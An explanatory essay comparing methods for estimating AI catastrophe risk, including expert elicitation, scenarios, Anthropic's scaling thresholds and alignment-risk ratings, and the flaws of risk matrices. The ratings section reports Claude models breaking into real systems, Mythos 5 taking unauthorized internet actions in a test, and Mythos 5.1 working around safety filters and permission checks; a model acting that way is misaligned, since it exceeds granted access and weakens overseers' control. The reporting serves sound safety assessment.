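In a public exchange with SaferAI's researchers, Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether multiplying estimates for separate steps was worth doing. He would tell cybersecurity experts what a new model can do and ask them directly how much yearly damage they expect. He guessed that this would give better estimates than a calculation from steps, even if the experts estimating the steps had an equally detailed description of the model. He also wanted experts to explain their totals, with calculations where useful, so that others could audit them.

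SaferAI's researchers replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about and agreed on them more readily. Roger thought easy agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every factor but not on the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine or about something the model omits, and the organizers' choice of model hides that disagreement.

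For example, two experts might accept all the invented figures that produce $173 million. One thinks small companies will buy better security after the first losses and expects $60 million in damage. The other thinks high profits will attract many more gangs and expects $600 million. A survey covering only the factors would not reveal this disagreement.

SaferAI's researchers answered that experts who give different totals may have pictured different events. One might be thinking of every ransomware attack and another only of attacks on small companies. A narrow question fixes the attacker, target and stage, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about the estimate itself. Experts often interpreted even SaferAI's narrow questions differently, but the researchers expected more of this with a broad question. They conceded that averaging over different interpretations might help,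 as when the average of a crowd's guesses beats most individual guesses, and that they had not tested this.

Roger was more concerned about what the model leaves out. Attacks may multiply once criminals see that they are profitable, or become less profitable as criminals use up the easiest targets and defenders spend more. Governments might intervene, AI might make new kinds of attack possible, and companies might use the same AI to find and repair their own flaws. Any of these could change the total by more than an error in one success rate would, and an expert who estimates the total directly can take them all into account.

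The researchers agreed that treating behavior on both sides as fixed was probably the method's biggest drawback for now, but they doubted that experts could do better by keeping all these effects in their heads. Roger's case depends on experts weighing the omitted effects, and a total alone doesn't show whether they did. An expert who answers $60 million may have thought carefully about defenders or may have adjusted last year's losses by feel.

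Roger wanted the most accurate total, while SaferAI also wanted to know where the risk comes from, so that companies could decide which safeguards to strengthen and which abilities to test. Experts could name the main causes without a model, but SaferAI's researchers thought a written structure made the experts' disagreements clearer.

### How to compare the two methods

SaferAI's researchers cited a textbook on expert judgment that points to studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996 in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates. They acknowledged that these results might not apply to AI-enabled cyberattacks.

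In a direct test, the organizers would randomly assign similar experts to two groups and give both the same information. One group would estimate next year's total losses from a particular kind of attack. The other would estimate the factors that determine that total, and the organizers would combine them using a formula fixed in advance. Both groups would state 90% intervals, which the organizers would compare with recorded losses. The test would need many kinds of attack, because one unusually good or bad year could favor the worse method by chance. It would also have to count all losses, whether or not AI was involved, because investigators often cannot tell how much AI contributed to an attack. Even a clear result would apply mainly to common attacks and provide little evidence about unprecedented ones.

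No one appears to have published such a test for AI-enabled attacks. SaferAI's researchers want to use both methods and compare them, but said they had lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

The closest study is *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the research organization GovAI, which used both methods to estimate damage from worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. In its scenario, AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the kind of software exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that caused an estimated $1 billion and $10 billion in damage in 2017. Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters answered questions about how willing and able attackers would be to launch such worms and how much damage was likely. They also estimated the total risk directly. Each wave of the survey had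 17 to 21 respondents.

In the step model, this ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. In the direct estimates, median yearly damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These figures measure different things, so they don't show whether the methods agree. The respondents had read an earlier version of the report, so the researchers' breakdown of the problem could have influenced the direct estimates.

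No one can yet compare the estimates with actual losses, because the estimates depend on hackers having an ability that Halstead and Righetti did not think AI had made widely available. The median expert expected AI to give hackers that ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking skills, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates looked conservative.

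The worm survey produced the reverse of the pattern that worried Roger. The authors, the median expert and the median superforecaster broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about its causes, especially how willing states would be to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers were. A survey that asked only for the total risk would have missed these differences, which matter when a company chooses a safeguard. Respondents thought that restrictions on a model would mainly stop less skilled attackers, so restrictions would do little if most of the danger came from states.

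Jackson and colleagues recommend running several models with different assumptions and treating agreement between them as a reason for more confidence. This works only if the models don't share errors. Two calculations that rely on the same nine experts could agree because the experts are wrong in the same way.

An assessor can also ask each expert for both the factors and the total. If an expert's factors multiply to $173 million but she gives a total of $60 million, the assessor can ask why. If she expects companies to improve their defenses, the modelers can add that to the calculation and ask the other experts about it. If she can't explain the difference, she needs to revise at least one of her answers.

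## Scenarios and verbal judgments in place of numbers

Breaking an attack into steps is useful even if an assessor assigns no numbers to them. She can describe how the harm might happen, identify which steps an AI system makes easier, and look for something that would stop the attack. She then gives her judgment in words, with her reasons.

### Following one scenario

A story in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate the procedure. A terrorist asks a molecule-design AI model for poisons that are cheap to make. He gets into a laboratory, follows the model's instructions to make a nerve agent, and spreads traces of it in 20 New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the subway shuts down.

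A poison attack requires a terrorist to have a motive, choose a poison, get into a laboratory, make the poison and release it. AI affects how he chooses and makes the poison, but it doesn't give him a motive or access to a laboratory. Because every step is necessary, one reliable barrier at any step would stop the attack, and an assessor can conclude this without estimating a probability.

She then looks for evidence of barriers at the steps that AI changes. One possible barrier is that the model isn't good enough to help. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the research organization RAND in which teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks, and using a language model made little difference to how workable their plans were. Newer models have weakened that barrier. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards,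 Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

The assessor then has to rely on the filters that block dangerous requests, and those can fail too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had earlier overlooked. A careful verdict on the scenario might be: "The risk is low as long as the filters work and someone checks them, because few terrorists could make the poison without help." This is more informative than "low" alone because it includes the conditions on which the verdict depends.

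The reasoning has two limits. A barrier against the subway plot doesn't stop a terrorist who steals a poison or chooses another method, so the assessor has to repeat the exercise for every route she can think of. And few barriers are completely reliable, so she is often left with a series of "unlikely" steps that she can't combine into an overall likelihood using words alone.

### Thresholds, safety cases and risk reports

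AI companies reason the same way in their safety documents. A capability threshold describes only the step of a scenario that AI changes. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies to systems that could "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The threshold leaves out how many people want such a weapon and how often they would succeed.

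A safety case starts with the claim that a system is safe enough for a given use and supports it with a structured argument and evidence. Anthropic drew on safety-case methods in 2024, when it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began requiring a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It now recommends that developers whose systems cross a threshold make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. For sabotage by AI systems inside the company that built them, Anthropic expects the argument to combine four barriers: limits on what the systems can reach, tests of whether they could do lasting damage unnoticed, monitoring, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive people.

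Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, its staff describe what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. They then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy doesn't require a probability at any stage.

Measurements still matter as evidence. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored. But Anthropic doesn't calculate its rating from such figures. Its staff weigh them as part of an argument in words, then choose a ranked category such as "low".

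### What a single probability leaves out

Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can assign a probability to an event that hasn't been described. A regulator checking a new drug for liver damage already knows what liver damage looks like and mainly needs to know how often it will happen, whereas the list of possible harms from frontier AI is incomplete. They also warn against the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

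An analyst can give a probability to Kaplan and Garrick's entry for everything nobody has thought of, but a hospital can't prepare for it. Scenario writers can't describe unimagined events either, but they can make the entry smaller by thinking of more events. The argument is therefore a good reason to write scenarios before estimating anything, but it doesn't settle whether to add numbers afterwards.

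Scenarios can also show what to prepare for. Harford repeats a story from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenario planning about a major maker of mainframes, the large computers shared by whole organizations. Its planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but gave little thought to what kind of machine would supply it in the 1980s and 1990s. Even a perfect forecast would not have warned them that people would want laptops and game consoles, but a short story about an office worker with her own computer might have.

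The planners forecast how much computing people would want, but they needed to know what to build. Similarly, a developer who knows only that a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a poison attack can't tell from that figure where to put a barrier. Carpenter and colleagues use the subway story to suggest some barriers. A government or company could watch for suspicious requests to the model, and security agencies could then check laboratories that hold the necessary materials and consider warning passengers.

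But the mainframe story is stronger evidence against a bare total than against numbers in general. SaferAI's researchers estimated each stage of a ransomware attack separately, so their model also showed where attackers tend to fail. The story also benefits from hindsight. A team writing twenty scenarios in 1975 might have included the personal computer along with nineteen futures that never happened, and the company could not have built products for all twenty. To choose among them, its managers would have needed some view of which were more likely.

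Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, objects to experts giving a single answer of any kind. *Keep it complex*, his 2010 commentary in Nature, argues that experts face pressure to treat every doubt as a calculable risk. He reserves "risk" for cases where people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. When people lack the probabilities, disagree about how to describe or value the outcomes, or don't know what the outcomes are, he wants experts to give plural and conditional advice, which sets out several defensible conclusions and the assumptions behind each.

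When giving such advice about a new model, advisers might tell a minister that release is acceptable if criminals take years to adopt new tools, but that if they take weeks, hospitals need time to repair their software before release. The advisers would also explain who holds each view and why. The minister would then have to choose openly and could not present the decision as purely scientific. Averaging the advisers' estimates would hide their disagreement.

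The plural, conditional assessments Stirling argues for can be expressed in numbers as well as words. The LEAP survey, for example, asked for separate probabilities under slow and rapid progress. A company that rates a risk "low" without stating its assumptions or any disagreement gives a single answer, just as it would by publishing one percentage.

### Thresholds that the company can reword

Vague terms let people reinterpret a rule when its original meaning becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's policy is a good test, because the company has revised it often and publishes a list of the changes. When it announced version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but staff couldn't tell whether those models had crossed it.

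Biology was the main example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because developers release more powerful models before such a trial ends.

Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in the unclear cases, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. By its own account, though, those safeguards were manageable. The next level could have required protections that no company can provide alone, or a pause in development. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such burdensome consequences gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 removed the implied promise to pause, which weakened the incentive to misread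 a threshold but also made crossing one matter less.

The threshold for AI that automates research has changed the most.

| Version of the policy | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Lower level: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Higher level: a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective computing power |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
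| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation |

The wording became more numerical, and Anthropic defines some of the terms precisely. "Competitive cost" means within a factor of five. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled rate means 81-fold growth, because two years of growth happen in one. Yet the company reworded the threshold in April and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Even with these numbers, people still had to decide what to compare the rate with and how much of any increase to attribute to AI.

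The July revision shows how much such a choice can matter. Suppose other causes would have halved the rate of progress, but AI doubled it, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count as a doubling, because the trend might well continue at the same pace and the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. That reading is defensible, but it means that AI could be responsible for half of the industry's progress without crossing that part of the threshold.

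Rewording can also make a threshold stricter for the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the version 3.0 threshold for novel weapons, which required potential damage "far beyond" that of disasters such as COVID-19. By version 3.4, damage comparable to that of COVID-19 was enough. Nobody can judge the motive for a revision from its wording alone, but the published list lets outsiders see each change.

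"Strong argument" is harder to define, and thezvi objects that Anthropic itself decides which arguments are strong. Williams and Freund make a similar criticism of the risk reports. Version 3.4 requires outside review only if a model crosses the research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, asks for it. Anthropic concedes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge every leading developer's arguments. Without outside judges, a verbal standard has the same weakness as a numerical limit that a company calculates for itself.

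### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives an early rating of the company's alignment risk, the risk that its models cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. It rates the risk that the models then in use would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Evan Hubinger, one of the report's two internal reviewers, later gave a figure of more than 10%. This doesn't contradict the rating, because his figure covers the next ten years and systems that nobody has built yet.

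Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, called the risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, reported no new concerning properties. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the full rating for that model as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". The mid-August risk report raised the rating to "low", and the September 1 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeated it.

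Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. It also describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet but took a series of unauthorized actions there. The testers had deliberately run the models without their usual cyber safeguards.

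The change suggests that Anthropic thinks the risk is higher than it had believed, or is less sure that it is very low. It doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 behaves worse than earlier models. In Anthropic's automated tests of behavior, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, whose risk the company had rated "very low" in June. The incidents were also new evidence about the older models, so a customer who chose Opus 5 for its better rating would be comparing assessments made before and after that evidence.

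The reader can't infer how much the risk rose. It had already risen with Mythos Preview without changing the label, and that rise could have been larger than the one that did. Even "increased uncertainty" could describe very different changes. Suppose Anthropic's assessors had put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%. They still think that figure the most likely after the incidents, but they allow a 5% chance that they have misjudged the models and that the true figure is 10%. Their overall probability becomes

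0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.5%

This is about 50 times the old figure and above the 0.4% at which the $2 billion delay becomes worthwhile. If they instead allow a 5% chance that the true figure is 0.1%, the overall probability rises only to about 0.015%. Either change could be described as a move from "very low" to "low", and readers will attach different figures to those words anyway.

A one-word rating also makes mistakes hard to notice. On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had called the alignment risk "low" while the body called it "very low". Either rating was plausible, so someone who read only the summary had no reason to suspect an error. Anthropic could make its ratings more informative without giving a probability by stating in advance what evidence would raise or lower a model's rating.

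### Dark speculation

Vivid scenarios can also be too convincing. A detailed account often seems more likely than a bare statement, although adding details can't make an event more likely. A bombing in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday can't be more probable than a bombing in Atlanta. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Officials who have read about the poisoned subway might pay for subway patrols and neglect a duller threat that would kill more people.

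Carpenter and colleagues propose a method they call dark speculation, in which one group writes scenarios and another judges them. The writers develop and refine a detailed causal account of a catastrophe, perhaps with the help of war games or AI, and include points at which someone could have prevented it. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to assess and price risks, then estimate the probability of the event over a given period and the damage if it happens. The organizer combines these estimates with estimates for catastrophes that have already occurred and publishes the scenario and the result. The process repeats until another round is not worth running.

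This approach is modeled on a US government terrorism insurance program that requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium from a street corner in Atlanta. The insurers receive the time of the attack, the weight of the explosive, the wind direction and the affected districts, and report their likely losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

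That exercise is a precedent for only half of the method, because the questions that Carpenter and colleagues quote are about the losses from such a bombing, not its likelihood. The details that help insurers calculate losses make the probability harder to state. The chance of that bomb going off on that exact corner on that exact morning is practically zero, so underwriters would have to choose a reference class, such as radioactive attacks on large American cities. Carpenter and colleagues don't specify how much of a scenario's detail an estimator needs.

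They use a mathematical model to show what an analyst loses by not speculating. Let λ be how often a kind of catastrophe happens each year, ξ the average damage each time, and π the chance that an analyst would think of it without the exercise. The expected yearly damage is λξ, and the analyst on average misses

(1 − π) λξ

A catastrophe that happens once in 200 years and costs $20 billion has an expected damage of $100 million a year. If π is 0.3, the analyst misses $70 million of that. Adding up the missed amounts over many scenarios gives the total she overlooks.

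This result assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If they overestimate the frequency tenfold, their figure is $1 billion a year. Under the model's rule, the analyst who overlooks 70% of the risk arrives at $300 million, which is closer to the truth. The model therefore shows that good estimates for imagined events are valuable, but not that underwriters can produce them. Insurers can correct their prices when claims arrive, but Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined catastrophe provides no such check.

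The proposal separates scenario writers from underwriters to limit the influence of vivid stories. Underwriters who didn't write a scenario have less reason to defend it and can give it a very low probability. This works only if they are less alarmed than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues show that if both groups are equally alarmed, one exaggerated estimate could push the total past the point at which a regulator would delay or ban a technology, especially in early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it. They also say that regulators should not impose the strictest rules merely because someone has imagined the end of the world.

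Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the method on AI, and write that the best way to find out whether it is useless is to use it. GovAI's study of computer worms had some of the method's features, but the same researchers wrote the scenario and ran the survey, and no underwriters took part. A proper trial would need separate groups and several rounds. It would also need some scenarios about smaller, more frequent harms, so that the organizers could compare the underwriters' estimates with what happened.

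The organizers would also have to decide how much to publish. Carpenter and colleagues want published scenarios to be a public good, but recognize that malicious people could learn from them. They add that an AI system acting against its overseers might choose harms that nobody had yet described, so some scenarios would have to stay secret, even though outsiders would then be less able to check the estimates.

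## Risk matrices and what their scores hide

Many organizations decide which risk scenarios to work on first with a risk matrix, a grid that crosses likelihood categories with severity categories and assigns each cell a rating. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) calls matrices the most widespread risk management tools and cites recommendations for them in healthcare, engineering and aviation safety. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also lets developers express a risk estimate with a matrix, and that one of the Code's examples pairs a probability of "unlikely" with an impact of "high".

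### Building and reading a matrix

*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, a 2013 paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, describes how oil companies build and use a risk matrix. The designers choose a grid size, most often five rows by five columns, divide the likelihood and consequence axes into ranges, and color each cell. Green usually means the risk is acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible", and red means the risk must be reduced. A team then lists the events it is worried about, estimates the likelihood and consequences of each, finds the matching cells, and ranks the events by score.

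The grid below has three levels on each axis. Each cell shows its score (likelihood rank times severity rank), followed by the range of expected deaths it covers. The largest possible loss is the world's population, about 8 billion.

| Likelihood over the next year | Below 1,000 deaths (1) | 1,000 to 1 million deaths (2) | Above 1 million deaths (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% (3) | **3**: 0 to 1,000 | **6**: 100 to 1 million | **9**: 100,000 to 8 billion |
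| 1% to 10% (2) | **2**: 0 to 100 | **4**: 10 to 100,000 | **6**: 10,000 to 800 million |
| Below 1% (1) | **1**: 0 to 10 | **2**: 0 to 10,000 | **3**: 0 to 80 million |

Real matrices rarely show expected deaths, and many have only words on the axes, so a manager with no statistical training can place a risk in a minute. A board can then see at a glance which risks are red. Ranked categories also make it easy to assign responsibility. In NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, a model in the fourth risk category needs approval from a business unit leader, and one in the fifth needs approval from an independent committee.

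### A small risk ranked above a large one

In an invented example, an AI system has a 12% chance of causing an accident that kills 1,100 people and a 0.9% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 900 million. Multiplying the likelihood rank by the severity rank gives the accident a score of 3 × 2 = 6 and the pandemic a score of 1 × 3 = 3. But the accident's expected harm is 132 deaths, while the pandemic's is 8.1 million, about 61,000 times as much. A team that worked down the list by score would deal with the accident first. Adding the ranks gives 5 and 4, which is still the wrong order. With multiplication, a 12% chance of five deaths also scores 3, the same as the pandemic.

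Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that errors of this kind come from the structure of matrices and not just from careless users. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox's work that uses a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the larger spill gets a higher severity rating, so the matrix rates it "high" and the smaller one "medium". The small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the large one.

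Very different risks can also share a cell. The middle cell of the grid runs from 10 expected deaths (1% of 1,000) to 100,000 (10% of 1 million), so two risks can both score 4 even though one is nearly 10,000 times as large as the other. Cox calls this range compression. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A reader can be sure from the cells alone that one risk is larger than another only if the cells' ranges don't overlap. In the grid above, 12 of the 36 pairs of cells meet this condition.

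### Rare and extreme risks

Most assessors would put an AI catastrophe in the bottom right cell, for events that are unlikely but kill more than a million people. The cell has no lower limit on probability, and its only upper limit on deaths is the world's population. It therefore includes both a one-in-a-billion chance of 1.1 million deaths, which is about a thousandth of an expected death, and a 0.9% chance of human extinction, which is 72 million expected deaths. It is the only cell in the grid whose range of expected deaths overlaps those of all eight others, so a reader who knows only that a risk belongs there can't tell whether it is larger or smaller than a risk in any other cell.

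Open-ended categories cause problems in other fields too. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel describe a matrix whose top category was any loss above $20 million, so a loss just over $20 million got the same score as one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil spill cost BP.

Better coloring doesn't solve the problem. Cox proposed a minimum standard, that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains this standard under the name weak consistency. Suppose the top right cell of the example grid is red and the bottom left one is green. The bottom right cell can't be green, because the pandemic in it is larger than many risks in the red cell. It can't be red either, because the one-in-a-billion event in it is smaller than many risks in the green cell. A designer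 who follows the rule has to make it yellow, so a risk with 8.1 million expected deaths would be monitored, and reduced "if possible".

Matrices do even worse when severe events are rarer than mild ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out Cox's demonstration, which uses a grid with two levels on each axis. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, the levels divide at 0.5, and for every hazard

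frequency = 0.75 − severity

Suppose a risk matrix splits severity and frequency at 0.5, and rates a hazard medium if only one of them is high and low if neither is. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 has a risk of 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 and is rated medium. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 has a larger risk, 0.14, but is rated low. Among hazards whose severity and frequency add up to 0.75, as they do in both examples, every medium hazard has a smaller risk than every low one. A team that used the matrix to prioritize these hazards would do worse than one that chose at random, which is why Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

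Severe accidents are often rarer than mild ones, because organizations try hardest to prevent the worst. Vatanpour and colleagues checked whether this pattern makes risk matrices misleading in practice, using 12 infections that can spread through donated blood and Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severe infections were much rarer than mild ones, with a correlation of −0.81. Risks rated "low" differed by as much as a thousandfold, but every infection rated "medium" was a larger risk than every one rated "low". This ordering failed only after the researchers added points generated from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice.

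That is somewhat reassuring for hospitals, but less so for AI developers. The blood data contained no high risks, and the researchers' severity scale spanned a factor of 10,000. The harms AI assessors discuss range from one death to 8 billion.

Krisper points out that an assessor who picks one cell can't record that an estimate spans several. The Samotsvety forecaster wavered between 0.2% and 20%, a range that spans all three rows of the example grid. For an event that kills millions, the score could be 3, 6 or 9, and the one the forecaster chose would not show this uncertainty.

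Some assessors add more factors to the score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The result runs from 1 to 64. If each of the three multiplied terms runs from 1 to 4, as those limits suggest, a frequent nuisance can score 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, the same as a rare event that is sudden, permanent and impossible to predict (1 × 4 × 4). The formula has no term for the number of victims, and the review found no explanation of how the developer scores each component. Krisper objects to a similar score in engineering because a fault that is easy to detect scores much lower, although detecting it doesn't make it less dangerous.

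### Why scores don't add up

Governments care about the total risk from all scenarios and all developers, and matrix scores can't provide it. Suppose twelve developers each release a model with a 0.9% chance of causing a disaster that kills more than a million people. Each developer's matrix gives a score of 3. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.991¹² ≈ 10.3%

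A regulator who put the whole industry on the same grid would give it the top score of 9. Adding the developers' scores would give 36, which is meaningless on a scale that ends at 9. The regulator couldn't calculate the combined chance from the scores either, because twelve risks of "below 1%" could combine to almost nothing or to more than 11%.

The same arithmetic lets an assessor lower a score by splitting a risk. A 12% chance of an attack that kills 2,000 people scores 6. If the assessor lists poisonings and power-grid attacks separately, at 6% each, both score 4 and the red or yellow entry at the top of the list disappears. Splitting the risk doesn't change the total expected deaths. The two scenarios have 120 each, which add up to 240 whether or not the scenarios are independent, as long as the assessor doesn't count the same deaths twice.

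Vatanpour and colleagues report that the international standard on risk assessment techniques acknowledges that no fixed number of low risks in a risk matrix is equivalent to a medium one. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time, and that it is unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

### What a matrix is good for

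The risk specialist Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a way to keep a workshop on track and prompt discussion, which he says is sometimes more useful than the rating. For example, if an engineer calls a failure "unlikely" and a nurse calls it "likely", the disagreement gives them something to discuss. Talbot accepts most of the critics' findings but says the critics examine poorly defined matrices in isolation from the inputs people use. Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices, provided that the results inform decisions and don't drive them.

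Matrices can also screen out small risks. Each risk in the bottom left cell of the example grid has an expected harm of at most 10 deaths, so a team can set those risks aside unless it has thousands of them. This works because the cell has an upper limit on both axes, but a team can't safely screen out risks in the bottom right cell.

Once the small risks are set aside, a team deciding how to spend its money needs to know what reducing each remaining risk would cost, which a risk matrix doesn't show. Cox therefore objects to spending money according to the matrix's categories. Halving a red risk might cost $1 billion, while eliminating a yellow one might cost $1 million.

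Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could find no published study showing that matrices improve risk management decisions. They argue that people who recommend the method should have to prove that its distortions do no harm. Later experiments have tested how well people understand matrices, which is easier to measure. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) gave 2,699 members of the British public information about invented flood risks. They asked 18 questions comparing the risks, such as which of two had fallen more.

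In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix got 7.6 questions right on average and people with a paragraph of text got 7.2, a difference that could easily be chance. The second experiment tested different labels for scales on which each level stood for a value five times as large as the one below it. People who saw the levels numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 scored 10.4 on average, while those who saw them numbered 1 to 5 scored 7.6.

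The new labels seem to have helped more than the grid. People who read text with those labels and a separate key scored 10.9, slightly more than people who had a standard matrix with the same labels and key. However, participants saw only one or two risks at a time, and a grid may be more useful when there are twenty. Most were also new to matrices, and the questions tested comprehension, not whether people chose better safeguards.

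Color can also distort choices. Sutherland and Protopopescu, in *Which risk should I fix?*, report experiments in which people favored actions that moved a risk from one color to another. If the color changes at 10%, cutting a likelihood from 10.5% to 9.5% may look better than cutting it from 9% to 2%, although the second cut is seven times as large. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias, and they are also the most likely to use matrices at work.

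### Rules that reduce the faults

Cox's conditions require a grid to have at least three colors, and a red cell must never share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell covers severities from 0.3 to 0.6, the red cell beside it covers 0.6 to 0.9, and both cover likelihoods from 0.3 to 0.6. For a risk in the green cell with severity 0.55 and likelihood 0.55, the product is 0.30, while for one in the red cell with severity 0.65 and likelihood 0.35, it is only 0.23. On a three-by-three grid with evenly spaced levels, the only coloring that meets all of Cox's conditions has a green left column and bottom row, a red top right cell, and yellow everywhere else.

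Designers shouldn't copy that pattern onto a grid with uneven levels, because on the example grid it would turn the pandemic green. They can do more by splitting the open-ended categories, adding rows below 1% and columns above a million deaths so that each cell covers a narrower range. A common way to do this is to set the numeric limits of the levels ten times apart.

Sutherland and colleagues recommend printing the real multiples on the axes, and Sutherland and Protopopescu advise against color when the aim is to inform. *Color and Risk Evaluation* quotes a possible exception for matrices used to tell people when they must act. Assessors can also report the cell without the score. Readers can see from "below 1%, above a million deaths" that the event would be a catastrophe, but not from a score of 3. If an estimate spans several cells, assessors can mark all of them.

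Organizations can also check their ratings against what happens. *Warnings based on risk matrices* proposes doing this with scoring rules based on probability forecasts of a hazard's severity. A weather service that issues hundreds of warnings could learn from such scores within a few years. An AI developer could do the same for fraud or minor security breaches, but not for the rare, severe harms in the bottom right cell of the matrix.

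## Risk bands and order-of-magnitude estimates

A risk band is a category with numeric limits, often ten times apart, such as "0.1% to 1%". An assessor who can't justify choosing 0.3% over 0.4% may still have good reasons to think the chance is between 0.1% and 1%. She places the likelihood in one band and the harm in another, and records why. Someone with better evidence can then show that she chose the wrong band, which is hard to do with a label like "unlikely" or a score of 2.

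### A banding scheme for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed scheme adapted from the nuclear and aerospace industries. It uses coarse risk bands to avoid false precision about unprecedented events. It also favours covering many possible harms roughly over covering a few precisely, a choice the paper defends as "a mediocre answer to the right question".

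Assessors use a spreadsheet workbook to write scenarios for each of an AI system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and networks, and the parts of society it could affect. They choose a severity level and a likelihood level for every scenario, and the workbook looks up a risk level from 0 to 9. The column headings below give the minimum number of deaths for each severity level.

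| Likelihood in the period | 1 | 20 | 700 | 40,000 | 3.5 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1% to 10% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
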